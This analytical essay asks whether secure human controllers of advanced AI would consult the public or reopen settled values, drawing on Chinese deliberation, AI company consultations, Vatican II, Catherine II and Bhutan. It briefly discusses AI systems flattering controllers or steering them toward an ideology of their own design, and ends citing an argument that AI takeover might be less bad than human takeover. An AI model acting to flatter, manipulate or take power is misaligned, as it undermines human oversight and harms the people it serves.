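The Chinese Communist Party can't lose an election either, yet its officials consult the public a great deal. A Chinese legal database contains 193 official documents on public hearings from 2001 and 1,833 from 2010. The political scientists He and Warren (2011) call this practice "authoritarian deliberation". They distinguish democracy, which gives people powers such as votes and rights, from deliberation, in which people influence one another through argument. The two usually go together, but a ruler can listen to arguments and be influenced by them while keeping the power to decide.

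China's rulers are not secure controllers, because they worry about unrest and work hard to prevent it. Their consultations are useful evidence about secure controllers only if some of the reasons for holding them would remain without that worry.

### Reasons to ask

A later article, *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017), suggests several reasons why officials consult the public. One is to get information. Subordinates who take orders have an incentive to keep what they know to themselves, so officials who rule by command easily make mistakes. Another is to contain discontent. Beijing's government receives more than a thousand petitions a day, and it's safer for people to argue in a meeting that officials run than in the street. Open meetings also help officials rebut the suspicion that developers have bribed them. And when a decision is bound to hurt somebody, consultation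 lets officials share the blame with everyone who took part.

Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has the right to decide, underlies most of these reasons to consult the public. People are less likely to obstruct a decision they think is legitimate. Baogang He and Mark Warren think the Chinese Communist Party needs new sources of legitimacy because its ideology persuades fewer people than it once did.

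Secure controllers would have less use for nearly all of this, since AI systems could supply both the information and the obedience. Nobody could dismiss them, even if people blamed them, but they might still dislike being blamed and want people to admire them.

### Sewage before scenery

The best-known case that He and Warren describe is Zeguo, a township in eastern China with about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. In 2005 its officials had a list of 30 building projects that would cost 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only about 40 million. They promised to fund whichever projects a random sample of residents rated highest.

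*Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how the organisers drew 275 people from the household register and offered them 50 yuan each, about $6, to attend for a day. The 257 who came considered arguments for and against each project, talked in 16 small groups led by local schoolteachers, questioned experts and rated the projects in a confidential questionnaire. James Fishkin, a professor at Stanford University, had devised this method, which he calls deliberative polling.

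People changed their minds in ways the officials hadn't foreseen. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for one sewage project rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Support for the second stage of a new town square, which was meant to improve the township's image, fell from 0.52 to 0.35. In general, people moved towards projects that would help the whole township and away from those that would help a few villages. The local people's congress approved the resulting list with the votes of 84 of its 92 deputies, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*. The government then built only the top 12 projects.

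So rulers who face no elections do sometimes bind themselves. The township's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, said he had given up some of his power to decide but gained more back, because people accepted the choice and the projects were easier to carry out. In a nearby town that had given land to chemical plants without asking anyone, villagers blocked the roads. Jiang's residents could have done the same, which is part of why consulting them made sense.

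Baogang He and Fishkin helped run the event they were evaluating, so their evaluation wasn't independent. Two-thirds of the participants were men, because each household chose whom to send, and the migrants who made up half the population were probably not on the register. Officials had also written the list of thirty projects, so residents could choose sewers over a square but couldn't add projects of their own.

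### Who gets an answer

Zeguo is one township with unusually willing officials. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested how officials across China respond to people who write to them. They posted a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments. In it, a man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and he asked for help getting Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households. Each county received one of four versions, chosen at random.

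| What the writer added | Effect on the chance of a reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% of counties replied |
| Others nearby had the same problem, and they would see what they could do together | Up 10 percentage points |
| He would have to report the problem to higher officials | Up 8 points |
| He was a loyal Party member of long standing | Up 4 points, which could be chance |

The hint about acting together also raised the share of counties that replied publicly from 21% to about 32%. The hint was so mild that most people who saw the design in advance expected it to have no effect.

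Officials therefore answered more often when they had reason to fear the public or their superiors, and satisfied controllers would fear neither. The 32% doesn't show how often officials would reply out of goodwill alone, because those who received the plain request knew that this man, too, could protest or complain to their superiors. Chen and colleagues also counted only written replies, some of which just told the man that his letter lacked detail.

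Other researchers put less weight on fear. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou sent over 1,200 appeals to Chinese local governments and found them about as responsive as similar offices in democracies. They argue that officials answer partly so that citizens will keep supplying useful information, though they too found that the intensity of local conflict helped predict how well the service worked. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *How institutionalized feedback works* that such governments also take ordinary complaints seriously, rather than responding mainly to threats of instability.

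Officials can answer a letter without letting it influence policy. In *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, Meng, Pan and Yang (2017) studied whether 1,377 provincial and city leaders take account of citizens' suggestions. They used a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list apply to them, so they can answer honestly without revealing which ones. Some lists contain an extra, sensitive item, in this case taking account of citizens' suggestions. If the average count were 2.0 without that item and 2.6 with it, about 60% of the people who saw it would have counted it.

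Chinese leaders who thought citizens and the state were hostile to each other were less receptive to suggestions from the internet. This result favours the optimists. Fear may make officials answer more letters but leave them less open to the suggestions in them. If so, controllers with no enemies might be more open to suggestions than China's rulers are, at least about how to achieve what they already want.

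### Firms that had nothing to say

Rulers who can't inspect every factory might consult its owner in the hope that the owner will then obey the rules. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested this in Vietnam, another one-party state, with a business association that has close ties to the government. The government was drafting a regulation to protect workers from dangerous chemicals. Malesky and Taussig divided 1,200 firms at random into three groups:

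- 388 firms watched a video about the association's work.
- 295 firms received the draft and watched a video explaining it.
- 517 firms had the same explanation and were then asked what they thought of each important clause.

About a year later, the association offered every firm a visit from a chemical safety expert. The firms in the third group were 8–10% more likely than the others to let the expert in. Assuming every firm that refused was breaking the rules, average compliance was 42% in the third group and 36% in the first. The share of firms that thought regulators knew enough about their industry rose by 24 percentage points among those asked to comment and by 17 points among the rest.

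Most firms got nothing for themselves by commenting. The safety experts judged that 72% of those asked gave no comment clear enough to act on, and the estimated effect on compliance was larger when the other 28% were excluded. Comments led directly to changes in only three cases. A year later, only 58% of the consulted firms remembered hearing of the draft. Yet 91% agreed that commenting had improved their opinion of its quality.

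The compliance result is less certain than the others because it depends on how many of the firms that refused a visit were complying. It holds if those firms were at most half as likely to comply as the ones that let the expert in. About 30% of the firms also dropped out between the two visits, though at similar rates in all three groups. The consultation was also real, and the consulted firms received a report on how the draft had changed. Some might have reacted differently if they had learned that nobody read their answers.

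Consultation does not reliably improve everyone's opinion of a ruler, however. Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, showed randomly chosen Chinese internet users the national legislature's new websites for public comment. Satisfaction with the regime rose only among less educated people who were excluded from politics. Wei, Yao and Zhang, in *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, showed people real posts from a government scheme that let the public ask for medical help online, and ratings of the government did not improve. Any approval gained may also go only to the officials who held the consultation. In January 2012, people who had taken part in Zeguo's budget meetings thought better of their local government than other residents did, but no better of the central leadership.

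### What rulers leave off the agenda

In China, officials choose the subjects of public deliberation. Most deliberations are local and concern city services or the economy, and officials try to stop them from spreading to other topics, according to He and Warren. Within those limits, participants can influence what the government does. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* finds that in one provincial consultative conference, suggestions from private entrepreneurs and professionals were as likely to be carried out as those from government officials.

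The limits on what citizens may deliberate about have also loosened. In 2005 Baogang He proposed at a workshop in Beijing that citizens' juries should examine petitions, and officials dismissed the idea as too idealistic because petitions touched on national security. About ten years later, several local governments were running such juries, and people were debating land seizures, demolition and compensation in public forums. In Huizhou, officials used a version of deliberative polling to settle a dispute over whether women who had married outsiders should have an equal share of their village's wealth. This question of justice between men and women is closer to a debate about settled values than the choice of sewers is.

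China's central government has also consulted the public on larger subjects. In 2008 it published a plan for reforming health care, received 27,899 comments online and issued a revised draft. But nobody asked the public whether the Communist Party should keep ruling. Under Xi Jinping, who took over the Party in 2012, the Party forbids discussion of constitutional or liberal democracy but has told lower levels of government to consult more. Rulers elsewhere have put bigger questions to church councils and royal commissions, but the Gulf's consultative councils are closer to the Chinese pattern.

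People don't often seem to raise such questions themselves. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, analysed more than 900,000 petitions on a major Chinese website and found that a substantial share concerned the problems of poorer people. Perhaps most people care more about welfare benefits and drainage than about the aims of the state, or perhaps they send only the petitions they know are safe.

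He and Warren think these practices could develop in either of two directions, but in the short run they expect the practices to make authoritarian rule more stable. An essay in the French review La Vie des idées (2026) agrees that such regimes consult people to stay authoritarian, since consultation lets them absorb information and calm discontent without giving up control.

Deliberation might instead lead gradually to democracy. People who are regularly consulted come to expect it, and officials find it hard to stop. When a meeting ends in disagreement, officials can't claim that everyone consented, so they increasingly hold a vote. He and Warren consider this less likely and know of no country that has become democratic this way. It would be even less likely under secure controllers. Officials in China have a reason to include more people because those left out can protest or go to court.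 If nobody could obstruct the controllers, only habit and embarrassment would stop them from ending the meetings.

### Consultations by AI companies

The companies that might become controllers have already asked the public how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The organisers turned the most widely supported principles into a "public constitution", which shared about half of its ideas with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

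Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. Both were research models, though, and customers kept using models trained on the company's own constitution. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

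OpenAI also began in 2023, with ten grants of $100,000 each to teams designing democratic ways to set rules for AI. It suggested questions such as how far people should be able to personalise an AI assistant and when a system should criticise public figures. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being.

OpenAI's collective alignment work of 2025 was more closely tied to its products. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drew up possible amendments, adopted some and put off or rejected others. The public influenced the company's written rules, but OpenAI chose the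 questions and decided which changes to accept.

Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the much longer constitution it published in 2026, and again kept the final decision. Asking the models was new and could matter a great deal if digital minds turn out to have interests. None of these exercises let the public decide whether the company should build more powerful systems or who should be in charge of them.

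This is much the same division as in China, but it's weak evidence about secure controllers. AI companies compete for customers and staff, and they face regulators who might impose rules if the companies seemed to ignore the public. Their consultations could stop once those pressures ended. On the other hand, a company racing its rivals has little time for long deliberations and may be reluctant to adopt rules that would put it at a disadvantage, and a secure company would have neither problem.

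### Wanting to be admired

People who expect secure controllers to keep consulting the public can reply that safety doesn't remove the wish for esteem. Very rich people still put their names on hospitals and worry about their biographies. If Inglehart is right that people care most about whatever they are short of, controllers who had everything else might care more about esteem than present rulers do.

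But a controller may be able to earn that esteem with a consultation that changes nothing. Most of the Vietnamese firms that viewed the regulation more favourably had said nothing that could have changed it. People can find out that they are being humoured, and Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment suggests that this makes them angrier than not being asked. According to He and Warren, consultation produces legitimacy only if participants believe they had some influence. Controllers with very persuasive AI systems might find it easy to create that belief.

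Whether a controller would hold a binding deliberation depends largely on how much more admiration it would bring than an empty consultation. Suppose a controller values their position at 100, the admiration from an empty consultation at 6 and the admiration from a binding one at 10. The binding one is then worth holding only if the risk of losing the position is below 4%, since (10 − 6) ÷ 100 = 0.04. The risk would probably be that low if the subject were the treatment of farm animals. If a deliberation on who should control AI carried a 20% risk, the controller would hold an empty consultation instead.

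If independent journalists or AI advisers, for example, exposed empty consultations and so reduced the value of holding one from 6 to 1, the controller would accept a risk of up to 9%. Publishing what people asked for and what happened to each request, as OpenAI partly did in 2025, also makes an empty consultation easier to recognise.

A very vain controller might accept a much higher risk. If they believed that history would honour them above all others for letting humanity choose its own future, they might value that honour at 50 and accept a 44% risk of losing their position to get it.

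## Have secure rulers ever reopened settled questions of their own accord?

A few rulers have opened settled questions to debate when nobody was forcing them. Pope John XXIII called a general council of the Catholic Church in 1959. Catherine the Great summoned deputies from across Russia in 1767 to write a new code of laws. The fourth king of Bhutan began giving up his powers in 1998, although many of his subjects asked him to keep them.

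### A pope who didn't need a council

A general council is a meeting of Catholic bishops whose decisions bind the whole Church. Popes once had reason to fear these councils, since the Council of Constance removed rival claimants to the papacy in the 1410s. But in 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that the pope had full authority over the Church and, under certain conditions, could define doctrine without error. After that a council could hardly threaten a pope, and many Catholics thought the Church would never need another. Pope John XXIII was much like the fully secure ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who has no reason to block a debate or to begin one.

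John XXIII announced the Second Vatican Council on 25 January 1959, three months after his election, when he was 77. He later said the idea had come to him suddenly while talking to his secretary of state, Cardinal Domenico Tardini. The historian Joseph Komonchak, in *Pope John XXIII and the Idea of an Ecumenical Council*, shows that this can't be quite right, because John had hinted at a council to his private secretary two days after his election and spent part of the winter studying the previous one. Two conservative cardinals, Alfredo Ottaviani and Ernesto Ruffini, also claimed to have suggested a council to him just before he became pope. Ottaviani wanted a council to correct modern errors.

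John faced no revolt. He worried that materialism and technical progress were weakening people's faith, he hoped for unity with other Christians, and he knew from his own historical research that earlier councils had renewed the Church. Komonchak finds that John's statements about the council's purpose stayed vague for months. Officials had discussed a council under each of the two previous popes, but neither pope called one. Both held the same office with the same security as John, so differences between the men or their times must explain why only he called a council.

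### Officials who could slow him down

John still needed other people's help. Komonchak thinks John would have found it hard to go ahead if Tardini had strongly objected, but Tardini agreed at once.

The other cardinals heard the announcement in silence. John asked all 74 for suggestions, and 26 replied, according to Komonchak's *Initial Reactions to Pope John XXIII's Announcement of an Ecumenical Council*. Of the 23 who worked in the Curia, the Church's central administration, only 9 replied. The Vatican's newspaper never printed the speech, and an official journal published the text about two months later. One defender of the Curia explained the delay by saying that John wanted to inform the absent cardinals first, but Komonchak replies that this would account for only a week or two of it. Cardinal Giovanni Battista Montini, who would later inherit the council as Pope Paul VI, reportedly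 told a friend that it was a hornet's nest.

The Curia then largely controlled the preparations. Bishops could propose any subject, and more than 75% of the people invited to make suggestions did so, according to the encyclopedia article *Vatican Council II*. But ten commissions turned the suggestions into draft texts, and New Catholic Encyclopedia's *Vatican Council II* notes that the heads of the matching Curia offices chaired these commissions. The Belgian cardinal Leo Suenens complained to John in 1962 about the drafts, 80% of which he considered unsuitable, according to Komonchak's *Determining the Council's Agenda*.

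The bishops met that October and soon began to reject the drafts. In November, 1,368 of them voted to stop discussing a text on divine revelation from Ottaviani's commission, while 822 voted to continue. The majority fell short of the two-thirds the rules required, but John withdrew the text anyway. Without his intervention, a minority could have kept the bishops working from a draft that most of them didn't want. The struggle continued under Paul VI, and Time's *Roman Catholics* reported an open rebellion by bishops against the Curia's attempts to block reform.

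Controllers who sincerely wanted a deliberation could face the same difficulty. Their staff and AI systems would write the briefing papers, and the controllers might have to overrule them.

### A change on religious freedom

Before the council, the Church taught that a Catholic state should favour the true religion and could restrict others. According to the magazine America's account of the 1965 debate, Ottaviani's side still held that the state must worship God as Catholics do. The reformers followed the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray, whose superiors had told him in the 1950s to stop writing about the subject.

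The bishops approved the Declaration on Religious Freedom by 2,308 votes to 70. It states that nobody, including a government, may force people to act against their religious beliefs or stop them from acting on those beliefs, within the limits of public order. Murray, who helped write the text, says in his commentary *Declaration on Religious Freedom* that the council wisely avoided the broader problem of relations between Church and state.

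This did reopen a settled value, against the wishes of some of the most powerful men in Rome, but it took little power from the pope. The declaration protects people from coercion, mainly by governments, but it doesn't give Catholics a right to reject the Church's teaching or a vote on what it should be.

According to O'Malley's *Vatican II* (2006), about 2,500 bishops from 116 countries took part in the council, and they produced 16 documents. Catholics still disagree about how much it changed. Some senior churchmen insist that it continued the Church's tradition in every important respect, and the documents never openly announce a break. O'Malley thinks that much did change. The language of continuity may have made change easier, because bishops could vote for a new position without saying that the Church had been wrong.

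Paul VI kept some subjects away from the bishops. In October 1965 a Brazilian bishop, Pedro Paulo Koop, presented a text in favour of married priests, and 43 other bishops endorsed it. Paul responded by writing to the council that a public debate would not be appropriate (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, 2023). He also created a Synod of Bishops to meet after the council, but *The Council after Pawley* notes that he gave it only an advisory role.

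### The commission on contraception

Paul also withheld the question of contraception from the council. The Church had long condemned it, but the pill, developed in the 1950s, led some theologians to ask whether the old arguments still worked. According to Mahoney (1989), in *The Impact of Humanae Vitae*, John set up a small confidential commission in 1963 to study population growth. Paul enlarged it to about fifty members, including doctors, demographers and married couples, and told the council to leave the matter to the commission. He later added 16 cardinals and bishops.

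Most of the commission came to favour change. When the cardinals and bishops voted in June 1966, nine of the 15 present were on that side, according to the National Catholic Register's *Humanae Vitae*. Four theologians dissented. By the account Mahoney quotes, they admitted they couldn't show contraception to be wrong by reasoning from human nature, so they relied on the Church's authority. They argued that if the Church had misled people so badly for so long, the Holy Spirit would seem not to have been guiding it. The philosopher Germain Grisez, who worked with one of the dissenters, disputes the usual story. He told Mann, in *New documents reveal inner workings of papal birth control commission*, that people who favoured contraception had shaped that story.

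Paul kept the ban on artificial contraception. In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI (1968) explained that he still had to examine the question himself despite the commission's conclusions, because its members had disagreed and some of their reasoning departed from what the Church had constantly taught. The second reason would apply to any recommendation to change the teaching, so hardly any commission could have changed his mind.

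A wish to protect his power probably doesn't fully explain why Pope Paul VI kept the ban on contraception. In 1967 he privately asked 199 bishops for their views. Only 25 replied, and just seven wanted him to restate the ban, according to archival research described by the National Catholic Reporter. If he mainly wanted support for a decision he had already made, this was a poor way to get it. He later said that he had often trembled at the choice before him. He also wrote that the Church did not make the moral law and so could not declare lawful what was unlawful. Controllers who believed that their AI systems already had the correct values could sincerely refuse to change them for much the same reason.

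Yet the consultation had effects Paul did not intend. Mahoney argues that the commission's existence suggested the teaching was open to doubt, and many Catholics concluded that they could follow their own consciences in the meantime. When the encyclical came out, it met protests unprecedented in the Church. Surveys in many countries have since found that most Catholics reject the ban. The ban remained official teaching but lost much of its influence over how Catholics lived.

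That could happen only because married couples could disobey. If controllers sought advice, rejected it and had AI systems enforce the old rule, people might have no way to act on their doubts.

### Catherine's deputies

Catherine was much less secure than either pope. She had no hereditary claim to the throne, which she took from her husband, Peter III, in a coup in 1762. He died in custody days later. Schlager Group's *Catherine II* describes her regime as still shaky when she planned her Legislative Commission, which was meant to replace the law code of 1649. She had a practical reason to want a new code, because the decrees issued since 1649 were a "chaotic sprawl", in the words of the Los Angeles Review of Books' *I Write on Human Skin*. Being seen as an enlightened lawgiver would also make her look more legitimate. Historians still debate which motive mattered more.

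The Presidential Library's *Catherine the Great's "Instructions" to the Legislative Commission issued* records that the commission opened in Moscow in August 1767. Its more than 500 deputies included nobles, townspeople, Cossacks, members of non-Russian peoples and peasants on state land. The serfs, who belonged to private landlords and made up roughly half the peasantry, had no deputies. Voters had to give their deputies written statements of local needs and burdens, which the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky considered the commission's most important innovation. Catherine therefore heard about problems she hadn't chosen to raise.

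Catherine II gave the deputies of her Legislative Commission a long Instruction on the principles of good law, much of it copied from Montesquieu and the Italian legal reformer Cesare Beccaria. It condemned torture and favoured equality before the law. It also asserted that a country as large as Russia needed an absolute ruler, so the deputies were not to debate that. She had also written criticisms of serfdom but removed them after consulting her advisers, according to the encyclopedia article *Instruction, Legislative Commission of Catherine II*. The month the commission opened, she reaffirmed that serfs could not petition her against their landlords.

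The deputies discussed serfdom anyway. Some wanted to limit what landlords could demand from their peasants and to have a special body collect the payments. Most nobles defended serfdom and their own privileges, according to the Presidential Library. In December 1768, after war broke out with Turkey, Catherine suspended the full assembly. The war was a real reason, because many deputies were army officers, but she did not recall them when it ended in 1774. Smaller committees kept working until 1771, and she used their drafts in later laws. Russia did not get a new code in her lifetime.

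Catherine may well have liked serfdom less than most of her noble deputies did. But nobles had helped her take the throne and served as her army's officers, so offending them was risky. After a huge revolt of Cossacks and peasants between 1773 and 1775, she drew closer to the nobles, and in 1785 she confirmed their privileges in a charter. Serfdom lasted until 1861. More security might have led to more reform, because a ruler who didn't need the nobles could have ignored their objections if she cared enough about the serfs to do so.

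### A king who argued for elections

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became the fourth king of Bhutan, a small country between India and China, in 1972. He was popular with most of the people who remained his subjects. In 1998 he handed the daily running of government to ministers elected by the National Assembly and asked the assembly to accept the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. Many members were reluctant. His father had given the assembly a similar power in 1969, but it gave that power up soon after Jigme Singye became king.

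In 2001 the king ordered a committee to draft a constitution. The government published the draft in 2005, and he and the crown prince took it to public meetings in all twenty districts. Many people reportedly begged him to go on ruling. He answered that a country should not depend on one person chosen by birth, since a later king might be bad. He abdicated in 2006, at 51. The next year officials held a practice election with four invented parties. The party that stood for tradition, whose colour was the king's yellow, won 46 of the 47 seats.

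In the real election of March 2008, nearly 80% of registered voters took part. Under the constitution adopted that July, kings must retire at 65, and parliament can start a removal process that ends in a referendum. The governing party has lost every general election since, most recently in 2024, and left office peacefully each time.

Of the three rulers, the king came closest to putting his own position at risk, but he did not consult everyone with a claim to be Bhutanese. In the late 1980s his government tightened its citizenship rules and required everyone to follow the dress and customs of the dominant northern culture. The Lhotshampa, Nepali-speaking people in the south, protested in 1990, and the government cracked down. More than 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The government said many were illegal immigrants or had left by choice.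 Refugees and human rights groups said officials had forced citizens out. The people in the camps had no part in the meetings or the elections, and most eventually resettled in the United States and other countries.

This history also makes the king's motives harder to judge. He had seen India absorb the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, after unrest in which its Nepali-speaking majority played a large part. In Nepal, a Maoist rebellion began in 1996 and the monarchy ended in 2008. He might have concluded that monarchs can keep their thrones by sharing power early enough, and elections could also soften foreign criticism over the refugees. If so, he was partly responding to a distant threat. But his reforms of 1998 came eight years before Nepal's king lost control of the government, when few people inside Bhutan were demanding change, and he didn't have to retire at 51 to protect the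 throne. He probably acted both from fear and from a sincere wish for reform, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Which questions the convenors held back

One might expect rulers to reserve the questions closest to their own authority. The three cases support this only in part.

| Convenor | What others could debate or change | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| John XXIII and Paul VI | Worship, religious freedom, relations with other faiths | Contraception, priestly celibacy, the pope's final say |
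| Catherine | Courts, trade, the rights of each social class | Absolute rule and, in practice, serfdom |
| The king of Bhutan | The form of government, including his own powers | The return of the people expelled |

Catherine and the popes kept the final decision for themselves, while the king of Bhutan gave up most of his power to decide. Some of the other reserved questions had little to do with the ruler's position. Paul would still have been pope if he had allowed the pill, but he would have had to admit that earlier popes had been wrong about it. Serfdom mattered mainly to the nobles whose support Catherine needed. In Bhutan, debating the refugees would have meant questioning what the king's own government had done. Controllers might therefore refuse to discuss past mistakes or their supporters' privileges, even if they were willing to discuss who should rule.

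The people with the most at stake were often absent from the deliberations. Serfs elected no representatives, the refugees were abroad, and no woman had a vote at the Vatican council. The commission on contraception did include married women, and most of its lay members favoured change. In a deliberation about settled values, digital minds and farm animals could easily be left out, as the serfs were.

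These rulers are worth studying because they called a meeting, so we can't use them to estimate how often secure rulers do. We can make a rough count for the papacy. John was the 37th pope elected after the Council of Trent ended in 1563, and only the second to call a general council. Some of the others reigned for only a few weeks, and popes before 1870 had more to fear from a council than he did. Still, the count suggests that a succession of secure rulers can go a very long time without calling such a meeting.

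None of these rulers was as secure as the controllers of advanced AI are assumed to be. Catherine could have lost her throne, Bhutan depended on India, and even John needed the cardinals' cooperation. They were also mortal. John was old and expected a short reign, and the king of Bhutan worried about what a bad successor might do. Controllers who expected to live for centuries would have no successor to worry about and could always put off reopening settled questions.

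## Would the controllers' own doubt or curiosity be enough?

John XXIII called the Second Vatican Council partly because he had studied earlier councils and thought the Church needed renewal. If controllers had similar motives, nobody would have to frighten, pay or flatter them into reopening settled values. In 2026 Seth Herd, who expects the first AGI to follow instructions, argued that secure power would tend to make people better and more thoughtful. Others replied that it might just make them comfortable.

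### How security might improve a ruler

Herd thinks most people are basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. Their behavior depends heavily on their circumstances, and fear and rivalry make it worse. On this view, power corrupted past rulers largely because they could never hold it safely. A king who lost his throne might see his whole family tortured to death, so he had reason to treat every rival as a mortal threat.

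Greed drove some of the worst abuses in history, such as King Leopold II of Belgium's treatment of the Congolese, whom he forced to collect rubber. By contrast, a controller whose obedient AI was far more capable than any person would need nobody's labour and could make everyone rich just by giving an order.

Other disasters came from bad information. A Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. An honest AI adviser could have told Khrushchev that the promise was absurd.

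The controllers would also have centuries to reconsider. Herd expects them to hear plenty of criticism and to ask the AI whether the critics have a point. They could order the AI to flatter them, but they would remember giving the order, whereas ordinary self-deception usually goes unnoticed. Herd also doubts that they would lock in their present values, since that would limit their freedom.

Herd guesses that one controller would have a 90–99% chance of producing a good or very good outcome, and that the most likely candidates would have a 1–10% chance of producing a horrible one, but stresses how uncertain these guesses are. The main danger is a sadist who would stay cruel however comfortable they were. A decent controller might also make a terrible moral mistake and never correct it, for example by failing to see that AI systems have interests. Others might want something that most people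 would hate, demand adulation or hold back moral progress. Herd would prefer to slow AI development and isn't recommending a dictator, but claims that one controller is less dangerous than many rivals who could each invent new weapons.

These probabilities are about how good the future would be, not whether anyone would reopen settled values. Herd told one critic that the controller's values might not need to change, because someone who cared even slightly about other people could tell the AI to improve their lives. A kind controller could do that forever without asking whether digital minds matter. So Herd could be right about the outcome for people, and it could still be reasonable to doubt that controllers would reopen settled values. Herd's prediction of long and honest reflection is the part of the argument that bears on that doubt.

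### Comfort, flattery and strange requests

Herd published the argument alongside a debate with an opponent who thinks that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. The opponent's example is Leopold, who was good to the Belgians while he was monstrous to the Congolese. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber only from the Congolese. The opponent adds that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that this did nothing to protect them. But settlers wanted their land, so this case doesn't separate the effects of greed from those of power either. It's hard to find any ruler who wanted nothing from the people he ruled.

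The opponent also doubts that controllers would accept an honest adviser, since rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them. With a flattering AI, a controller could drift into a private world in which other people seemed less and less real. Herd concedes some of this for the short term. Leaders attract flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful subjects, and they might tell an AI to avoid those subjects too.

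Another critic objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and usually only after entertainment and shopping have failed to distract them. Superintelligent AI could provide distractions that never stopped working. The critic imagined a three-year-old ruler whose AI grants every wish and whose mind matures only if the child asks for it. Such a child would probably not grow up wise. The comparison is unfair to adults, who know from experience that they can be wrong, but adults would also have to want to change.

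If AI could alter minds, even a curious controller might first ask to feel permanently content, or to be rid of a nagging doubt, and then never wish to reflect again. Much would also depend on how developers had trained the AI. It might point out contradictions in what the controller said, or it might recommend a religion, or an ideology of its own design, and truthfully promise that this would make the controller happier.

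Other readers pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A controller with this worry might shape the whole culture to keep people's good opinion. Herd agrees that the worry would remain but thinks the simplest way to earn admiration is to give people what they want. But earning admiration this way, like holding the empty consultations that make people feel heard, gives the controller no reason to question settled values.

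### A race between two events

The disagreement comes down to two chances. Let e be the chance that the controller begins real reflection in a given year, and k the chance that they close it off for good, perhaps by having an AI remove their doubts. If both chances stay the same and the two things never happen in the same year, the chance that reflection comes first is

e ÷ (e + k).

| Yearly chance of starting reflection (e) | Yearly chance of closing it off (k) | Chance that reflection comes first | Average wait until one or the other happens |
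|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 25% | 12.5 years |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 48 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 1,000 years |

A controller with very little curiosity will still reflect eventually if they never do anything irreversible. Herd's optimism depends on the chance of an irreversible change being close to zero, and so on the claim that people don't like to lock themselves in. The critics think such a change could easily be more likely than reflection, because a comfortable person might make many requests that would change them, and only a few of those would lead to better thinking about values.

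Nobody has data on either number, and both would probably change over time. If e starts at 2% but falls by a tenth each year as the controller settles in, the chance that reflection ever begins is only about 18%, even if k is zero. About 16 of those percentage points come from the first 20 years, so having centuries available adds little. Status quo bias is one reason to expect curiosity to fade. Boredom might increase it instead, and Herd partly relies on that.

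### Experiments with power

Psychologists can't study absolute power, but they have tested whether weaker kinds make people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. In the first group, 33% drew it to look right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% in the second.

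That experiment involved only a few dozen students. *Many Labs 3* (2016), by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, retested ten findings, including this one, with more than 2,000 students from about 20 participant pools. It found no clear effect of power on perspective-taking. Remembering an hour of power is a weak substitute for having it, so this result doesn't prove that real power is harmless. But the claim that science has shown power to destroy empathy is based on weak evidence.

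Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would be paid. Leaders with more followers or more options more often took extra for themselves in ways that left the group worse off. Those who had scored well on honesty did this less at first, but power affected them too. This counts against Herd's view, although these leaders could use the money, while satisfied controllers would already have more than enough.

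Jon Maner and Nicole Mead came closer to testing Herd's claim in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), because they varied how secure the leaders were. Most leaders did what was best for the group, but those who liked to dominate others and might lose their position withheld useful information and excluded a highly skilled member. Leaders who liked to dominate did not do this when their position was safe. Fear of losing power seems to have caused the bad behaviour, as Herd would predict, but the experiments were short.

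Less defensive people don't necessarily listen more. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) found that people with more power gave less weight to advice because they were more confident in their own judgment. In one of the experiments, their final answers were also less accurate. Controllers might learn to trust an honest AI adviser on facts if it was obviously reliable. But events seldom prove anyone wrong about values, so controllers would not get the same evidence for trusting its advice on them.

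### Who ends up in control

These experiments assign power at random, but nobody will choose the controllers of AI that way. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that people who would take over the world are probably worse than average. They are more likely to have dark triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI system. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

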